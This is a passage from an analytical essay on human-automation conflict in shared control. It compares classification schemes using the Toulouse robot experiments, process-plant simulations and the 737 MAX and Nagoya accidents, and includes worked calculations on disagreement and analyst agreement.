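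Dehais and colleagues offer several explanations. People find it harder to give up a goal the longer and more strongly they have been committed to it, and the mission's purpose was to identify the target. Stress can also narrow attention. The researchers think stress explains their results better than a busier video image does, because the visual task did not become harder when the alarm appeared.

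They conclude that the conflict itself narrowed the operators' attention. The experiment doesn't establish this, since it had no group that examined the target without a conflict. The nine operators had been spending more and more time on the video since the start of the mission. Before the battery signal, they had already looked at fewer areas of the screen than the other four. Their narrow focus may therefore have caused the conflict, by making them miss the alarm, as much as it resulted from the conflict. The final comparison is also uneven, because the four who let the robot go were no longer steering, so they had less need to watch the video and less reason for a fast heartbeat.

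How much tunnelling contributes to accidents is equally uncertain. Tessier and Dehais cite a report by the BEA, the French air accident investigator, that attributes more than 40 per cent of casualties in light-aircraft crashes to tunnelling. In 2003, Dehais and colleagues had cited a BEA report for the same figure but attributed the casualties to perseveration, which often occurs with tunnelling but is distinct from it.

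A machine that could detect tunnelling might be able to intervene at the right time. Tessier and Dehais combined eye movements and heart rate into an index and published the results for two operators, one who experienced tunnelling and one who did not. The index stayed high in the first case and fell in the second after the conflict ended. But it had peaked for both operators while they were steering by hand, before the battery signal. The index therefore did not show which operator was about to miss the alarm when the machine would have had to decide whether to intervene.

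### Taking the display away

Another alarm is unlikely to help an operator who is already ignoring three alarms. The Toulouse researchers instead replaced what the operator was looking at with an explanation, a technique they call a cognitive countermeasure.

They first tried this in December 2002 with pilots flying a simulator towards a fogbound runway, where the safe decision was to turn back to another airport. An experimenter blanked the navigation display the pilot was concentrating on, showed short warnings in its place, and then sent an explanation to the central display. Of the 12 pilots who received this help, 9 turned back, compared with none of the 7 who flew without it.

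The comparison is less decisive than it looks because most of the pilots who flew without the countermeasure had less time to change their minds. All twelve who received it had circled the airport at least twice before the experimenter triggered it, while five of the seven who flew without it had crashed or landed after only one circuit. Of the three who persisted despite the countermeasure, one had already made five circuits and said he never noticed it. The other two said they had deliberately flown badly to test the simulator.

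The wording of the message also mattered. Pilots who read "Don't land" thought it was a simulator fault and ignored it. They acted at once when the message became "Fly back to Blagnac" or "Immediate overshoot", which gave them an alternative to landing.

In the second robot test, with 11 operators, the message "Battery failure, robot returning to base" replaced the panoramic video for four seconds. Nine operators gave control back immediately. In the first test, only 4 of 13 had let the robot return. An exact test gives a probability of about 0.02 that a difference this large would arise by chance, but these were separate experiments, and Tessier and Dehais report no comparison group in the second. Because the countermeasure both removed the video and displayed a message, the results can't show whether the same message printed across the video would have been enough.

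Removing the video for four seconds did little harm to a slow robot near a panel, but a driver in traffic or a pilot close to the ground may need the display at that moment. The experimenters also chose when to remove it, whereas an automatic system would sometimes blank the screen of an operator who already understood the problem.

Dehais and colleagues considered changing the operator's authority instead, with the system shifting control when it detected a conflict. They argue that this would not be enough alone, because an operator who doesn't understand the machine's behaviour will keep trying to override it. If the robot had been guaranteed control, it would have returned home, but the nine operators would probably have reported that the joystick was broken.

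### The two who refused

Two operators in the second test kept control after reading the message. They said they had understood the conflict but thought they had enough time to operate the robot before the battery ran out. Attentional tunnelling doesn't explain their decision, since they had received the information and could say why they disagreed.

The message reported the battery failure but did not include how long the battery would last. The robot's procedure was to return home at once, even if the operator was close to finishing. The two operators therefore still disagreed with that procedure about a fact, how much time remained, and perhaps also about how much risk was acceptable.

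Suppose the return journey takes two minutes and reading the second message takes one. With ten minutes of charge left, the robot can do both, and the two operators are right that it doesn't need to return immediately. With two and a half minutes left, it can't do both, and the conflict is over a resource. An operator who knows this and still wants to read the message, even if it means losing the robot, has a different view of what the mission is for, so more information about the battery would not settle the conflict.

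The case therefore contains all three kinds of conflict. Examining the target and driving home both draw on the same battery, although the shortage in the experiment was simulated. The nine operators in the first test lacked information even though it was on the screen. The goals were opposed throughout the struggle because the robot could not stay at the target and return to base at the same time.

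If conflicts are classified by whether sharing information ends them, the same event falls into different classes for different operators. The nine operators who gave control back when they read the message had an information conflict. For the two who refused after reading it, the conflict remained because of a shortage, a different estimate of the charge or a different goal.

A fixed rule about authority works badly for this mixture, because an operator who always has priority can miss the alarm and drain the battery, while a robot that always has priority abandons the target even when there is time to finish. A better rule would let the operator take control until the charge falls to what the return journey needs, plus a margin, and give the robot a control guarantee from then on. The robot would need a reliable estimate of its remaining charge. The operator would need to see the remaining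 time on the video itself, where the nine operators were already looking.

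## Other classifications and what the three classes miss

The three classes sort conflicts by what the agents want or lack. Other researchers sort them by the step, from intention to action, at which human and machine diverge. *A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine* (Itoh, Flemisch and Abbink, 2016) names five possible sources of conflict: intent, information gathering, information processing, decision-making and action implementation.

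A motorway drive can illustrate all five. If the driver wants to take the next exit but the car's route continues straight, they differ in intent. If the car's radar detects an object that the driver can't see, they differ in information gathering. If both detect it, but the driver takes it for a plastic bag and the car takes it for a rock, they differ in information processing. If both take it for a rock, but the driver would swerve and the car would brake, they differ in decision-making. If both would swerve left, but the car turns the wheel sooner or harder, they differ in action implementation.

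### Conflicts that develop in stages

A single conflict can pass through several of these steps. Wen (2023) studies how this happens in oil and chemical plants in a Memorial University thesis, *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict*. Wen attributes conflicts to contradictory observations, states, goals and actions, but mostly works with the stages of observation, interpretation and action. An observation conflict exists when the operator's reading and the controller's differ by more than one standard deviation of the normal readings. If the operator and controller then act differently on the equipment, an action conflict follows.

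In one of Wen's simulations, sand gets into the level sensor of a tank that separates oil from gas. The controller raises an alarm, but the operator sees a normal level on a separate gauge and flushes the sensor. Wen records an observation conflict but no action conflict, because the operator never touches the control valve. Under Pizziol and colleagues' definition, this isn't a conflict, since no actions are opposed.

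Counting such cases is useful if it lets operators settle a disagreement before it affects the equipment, but there may be no time for that. In another of the simulations, the sensor shows the level rising while the operator sees it falling. The automated system and the operator start moving the valve in opposite directions in the same second that the alarm sounds. The valve breaks about seven minutes later, and the tank overflows.

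Wen's stages work less well when the goals differ. In a simulated attack on a chemical reactor, a hacker changes the controller's target concentration from 2 to 2.5 kilomoles per cubic metre and locks the new value. The operator tries to raise the coolant temperature, and the controller reverses the change. Wen records first an observation conflict, because the concentration is not what the operator expected, and then an action conflict. But the concentration has risen to 2.5, so the reading is correct. The operator and the controller have different targets, which is a goal conflict in the Toulouse scheme.

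### Conflicts between bodies of knowledge

Conflicts can also lie within one decision-maker's knowledge. Vanderhaegen calls these "contradictions" and separates them from "interferences", which arise between the instructions that different decision-makers follow. He calls both "dissonance".

Vanderhaegen and Carsten (2017), in *Can dissonance engineering improve risk analysis of human-machine systems?*, give the example of cruise control on a flooded road. The driver has learned not to brake or accelerate when the tyres lose contact with the road, and also that braking switches off the cruise control. These two rules conflict if the driver wants the cruise control off. The cruise control may also speed up the engine to keep its set speed, although the driver knows the car should not accelerate.

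The first problem is a contradiction and the second an interference. Only the interference could be a conflict in the Toulouse sense, because it involves two agents. The driver may be able to escape by pressing an "off" button, which the researchers include in their list of rules, so the danger depends partly on whether the driver remembers the button in time.

Vanderhaegen and Carsten list 15 kinds of dissonance, grouped by whether people have no account of what the system should do, a wrong one, a single one or several. The list includes conflicts of emotion and conflicts between designers and users. It is useful for finding problems that an analysis of one pilot and one autopilot would leave out, but its labels can be misread. A "conflict of goal", for instance, means an unexpected discovery that reveals a mistaken starting point. Vanderhaegen and Carsten also class automation surprise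 as a "conflict of intention", whereas Pizziol and colleagues treat the surprises they studied as information conflicts.

### Reasoned disagreements and automation failures

In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) examine "reasonable disagreements", in which a person and an artificial system both have grounds for their conclusions and need to discuss them. They argue that the conflict depends on how the person sees the machine. Someone who sees it as an advanced tool will treat a disagreement as a technical matter, such as which method to use or how to weigh the evidence. Someone who sees it as a humanlike teammate may also object that it has taken over a colleague's role or failed to support the team.

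The paper presents this theory as preliminary because there is little evidence yet about humanlike conflicts with machines. The theory also concerns judgements more than vehicle control. An autopilot that cannot explain itself or discuss a decision offers little opportunity for the kind of exchange the theory describes.

van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, classify failures of automation instead of conflicts. A "basic" failure is a breakdown, as when a sensor stops working. In a "design-induced" failure, the equipment works as programmed but acts against the users' or designers' goals. A "coordination" failure can arise when the automation and the operator use different information, or when the automation acts too fast for the operator to follow. A "systemic" failure can involve several automated functions that interfere with one another.

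The scheme by Van Paassen and colleagues covers the faulty agent that the three classes leave unclassified. They look for the mechanism behind a failure, which is closer to what a designer needs to change than its visible symptoms are. Their scheme complements an earlier one by Skraaning and Jamieson, which sorts failures by those symptoms.

### How the schemes compare

The table matches each scheme to the three classes as closely as its definitions allow.

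| Scheme | Resource conflict | Information conflict | Goal conflict | What the three classes lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itoh and colleagues | No separate source | Information gathering and some information processing | Intent | Separate places for decision-making and action implementation |
| Wen | No separate kind | Observations, states and some interpretations | Goals | Disagreements that have not yet led to opposing actions |
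| Vanderhaegen and Carsten | No separate kind | Conflicts of information, and most automation surprises | Conflicts of interest | Contradictions within one person's knowledge, and conflicts of emotion |
| Matthews and colleagues | Conflicts over physical space set aside | Evidence that only one partner has | Mostly set aside, because the team's main goals are given | Choice of method, weighting of evidence and personal dislike |
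| van Paassen and colleagues | No separate class | Some coordination failures | Some design-induced failures | Breakdowns |

Unlike the five alternatives, the Toulouse scheme has a class for conflicts over scarce resources. This is an advantage, even though documented resource conflicts are rare. If a car brakes too hard for the driver to swerve, an analyst using Itoh and colleagues' list might classify the conflict under decision-making or action implementation, and neither label would prompt the analyst to ask how much grip the tyres had left.

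### Three cases in each scheme

The next table places the 737 MAX accidents, the Nagoya accident and the robot experiments in each scheme. Under "Robot", "the nine" are the operators who missed the low-battery signal in the first test, and "the two" are those in the second test who read the warning and kept control.

| Scheme | 737 MAX | Nagoya | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three classes | Information: MCAS acted on a false reading | Goal: the crew wanted to land while the autopilots flew a go-around | Information for the nine, who missed the signal; unclear for the two, whose reasons were mixed |
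| Itoh and colleagues | Information gathering: MCAS relied on one faulty sensor | Intent: landing and climbing away are different aims | Information gathering for the nine; decision-making for the two, who knew about the battery |
| Wen | Observation, interpretation, then action: the trouble began with a sensor | Goals, then action: the two sides moved different surfaces for different purposes | Observation for the nine; interpretation for the two, who drew their own conclusion from the warning |
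| Vanderhaegen and Carsten | Automation surprise: the crews did not expect the software's commands | Automation surprise: pushing the column made the autopilots trim the nose up | Tunnelling for the nine; "barrier removal" for the two, who overrode a safety procedure |
| Matthews and colleagues | Weighting of evidence: MCAS gave one sensor all the weight | Poor fit: the main dispute was over the goal, not the evidence | No reasoned disagreement for the nine; a reasonable one for the two, who could justify their choice |
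| van Paassen and colleagues | Basic, then design-induced: a sensor failed and the software responded badly | Design-induced: the autopilots worked as programmed but opposed the crew | Coordination for the nine, who lacked the robot's information; poor fit for the two |

Wen explicitly places the 737 MAX accidents in this sequence. The other placements come from applying each scheme's definitions, and an analyst could defend different answers for some of them. For example, the crew's poor understanding of the automation at Nagoya could also count as a coordination failure.

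The Toulouse scheme separates the 737 MAX from Nagoya better than Vanderhaegen and Carsten's list, where both count as automation surprises. Itoh and colleagues' scheme does better with the robot because it separates operators who never noticed the warning from those who noticed it and made a different decision.

### Same goal, same information, different action

Two agents can agree on the goal and the measurements but still weigh the measurements differently. Suppose a pilot and an automatic system both want to avoid an approaching aircraft. They have the same two measurements, scored from 0 to 1. The aircraft scores 0.8 for nearness and 0.3 for closing speed. Each agent calculates the danger with its own weights and turns away if the result is above 0.5:

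danger = (weight for nearness × 0.8) + (weight for closing speed × 0.3)

| Agent | Weight for nearness | Weight for closing speed | Danger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.65 | Turns away |
| Automation | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.45 | Holds course |

Exchanging measurements would not change this conflict, and the agents neither lack a resource nor have contradictory goals. The conflict therefore seems to fit none of the three classes.

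Matthews and colleagues analyse differences of this kind with the Brunswik Lens Model, which compares the weight a person gives each cue with how well that cue predicts the outcome. In their research, they taught participants how strongly each cue indicated a security threat, then asked them to judge whether a human figure was a threat. Participants could see some cues themselves, while a human or AI partner supplied others from sensors.

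The participants weighed the cues fairly sensibly overall, but they gave some cues, including signs of aggression, less weight when the partner supplied them than when they saw them directly. This suggests that information an operator is told may not have the same influence as information the operator sees. Nobody was sharing control of a vehicle, so the result does not show how often such differences cause steering or flight conflicts.

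Agents can also make the same decision and differ only in timing. Suppose a driver and a steering system both intend to turn the wheel by 20 degrees, at 20 degrees per second, but the system starts half a second earlier. The gap between their intended angles grows to 10 degrees, stays there for half a second and then closes. During that second and a half, they pull the wheel in opposite directions. If the wheel stays halfway between the two intended angles, and each agent applies 0.1 newton-metres for every degree between the wheel and its own intended angle, the opposing torques each reach 0.5 newton-metres.

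Dehais's formal test from 2004 can represent this conflict because it attaches a period to every aim. "Start turning now" and "keep straight for another half-second" cannot both hold during that half-second, so an analyst could call this a goal conflict. But the usual remedy for a goal conflict is a trade-off between goals, and here both agents already aim to make the same turn and only need to start it at the same time.

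Under Pizziol and colleagues' definition, a difference in force is a conflict only if the actions lead to different states. This happens when the system turns the wheel so hard that the car follows a tighter curve than the driver wants. If the driver and the system have the same target path and the car follows it, there is no conflict even when the system supplies nearly all the torque, though the driver may still feel pushed aside. Varga and colleagues can record that imbalance because they measure the mismatch in effort separately from the direction of the commands.

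### Whether a judgement is a kind of information

Pizziol and colleagues could argue that these cases are information conflicts, because their 2012 paper counts procedures and opinions as information. The pilot's weights are an opinion about what matters, and the automation's weights are part of its procedure. A rule about when to start turning is also a procedure.

This is a fair reading of the paper, and one of its two remedies still works. The pilot and the automation could share the decision, for instance by turning only when both agree, although that would be dangerous if the automation were wrong and time were short. The other remedy, informing the other agent, works less well. An agent can use a correct altitude as soon as it receives it, but learning the other agent's weights only explains why they disagree and doesn't yet give it a reason to adopt those weights.

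The 737 MAX shows why the difference matters in design. Van Paassen and colleagues imagine a person watching MCAS's input signals. The sensor indicated a dangerously high angle of attack from the start of the flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. A person with some knowledge of how aircraft fly would have concluded that the sensor had failed. MCAS had no rule for reaching that conclusion, so more data alone would not have helped. The redesign added a second sensor reading and a rule that keeps MCAS off unless the two readings are within 5.5 degrees of each other.

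The broad definition of information has another drawback. If two agents have compatible goals and enough resources but still choose different actions, they will nearly always differ in some belief, procedure or opinion. The information class therefore includes almost every conflict that the other two classes exclude, which makes it less useful to a designer deciding what to fix.

It would be better to divide the class into conflicts that arise from different data and those that arise from different judgements of the same data. When sorting conflicts, an analyst could also ask whether the agents would still act differently if they had the same measurements. If they would, the designer should examine the agents' rules and weights, preferably against a record of past outcomes, before adding another sensor or message.

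### When the machine is right

Most remedies for conflict aim to end it, but Itoh and colleagues point out that conflict can be useful when the machine is right, because the machine may be warning the operator, assisting or overruling a mistake. If the human is right, the conflict is a nuisance or makes performance worse.

Knowing a conflict's class is not enough to tell which agent is right. The 737 MAX accidents and the robot's first test both involved information conflicts, but the pilots were right to oppose MCAS, and the nine operators were wrong, under the mission's rules, to keep the robot from going home. At Nagoya, either goal would probably have been safe on its own. Itoh and colleagues' five sources have the same limitation, since two agents can be known to have gathered different information without it being clear whose is correct.

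Even when the automated system is right, its opposition helps only if the operator understands it or the system can override the operator. The nine operators did not understand the opposition, and the system could not override them.

Opposition may also influence people over a longer period. Vanderhaegen and Carsten describe British trials of a system that kept cars to the speed limit unless the driver overrode it. On a scale where a more negative score means a stronger intention to comply, participants averaged −0.90 before the system was enabled, −1.14 after four months of driving with it, and −1.28 after the researchers disabled it. Vanderhaegen and Carsten see this as a benefit of dissonance. But the averages have no comparison group, so taking part in a trial may have changed some drivers' attitudes.

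To decide which agent should prevail, a designer needs to estimate how often each is right. Suppose there are two possible actions, exactly one is correct, and the human and the machine make mistakes independently. If the human is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, then:

chance that the human is right when they disagree = h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)]

If the human is right 95 per cent of the time and the machine 90 per cent, the human is right in about 68 per cent of their disagreements. If the machine improves to 99 per cent, the human is right in only about 16 per cent. The accuracy figures have to come from the situation in question, because a pilot who is highly reliable in normal flight may be much less reliable in a sudden emergency. The designer also has to consider which mistake would do more harm, because a machine that is usually right may still be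 the wrong one to obey if its rare errors are fatal.

### Whether analysts would agree

Two analysts who use the same classification should usually assign a case to the same class. Pizziol and colleagues classify the MD-88 and Ressac cases themselves and explain their reasoning, but they do not report testing whether independent analysts would agree.

Vanderhaegen and Carsten cite earlier work for the entries in their list. The citations show where the ideas came from, but not whether two readers would apply them in the same way. The wording also varies within the paper. In the list, they describe tunnelling as "cognitive blindness", but in the text they call it a conflict of perception, which is the list's label for a different entry.

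The different labels for automation surprise are not evidence that analysts are inconsistent, because they come from different schemes. A proper test would give several analysts the same case descriptions and the same definitions, and have them work separately. The researchers could then calculate Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two analysts agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

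The correction matters here because most of the documented cases are information conflicts. Suppose two analysts each put 80 per cent of cases in that class and 10 per cent in each of the other two. They would agree on 66 per cent of cases by chance (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). If they agreed on 80 per cent, kappa would be only 0.41, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

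The test should therefore include enough resource and goal conflicts, as well as difficult cases such as that of the two robot operators who refused to give up control. It could also give half the analysts a fixed statement of each agent's goals. If those analysts agreed with one another much more often than the rest did, the main difficulty would be identifying the agents' goals, and clearer definitions of the three classes would help little.
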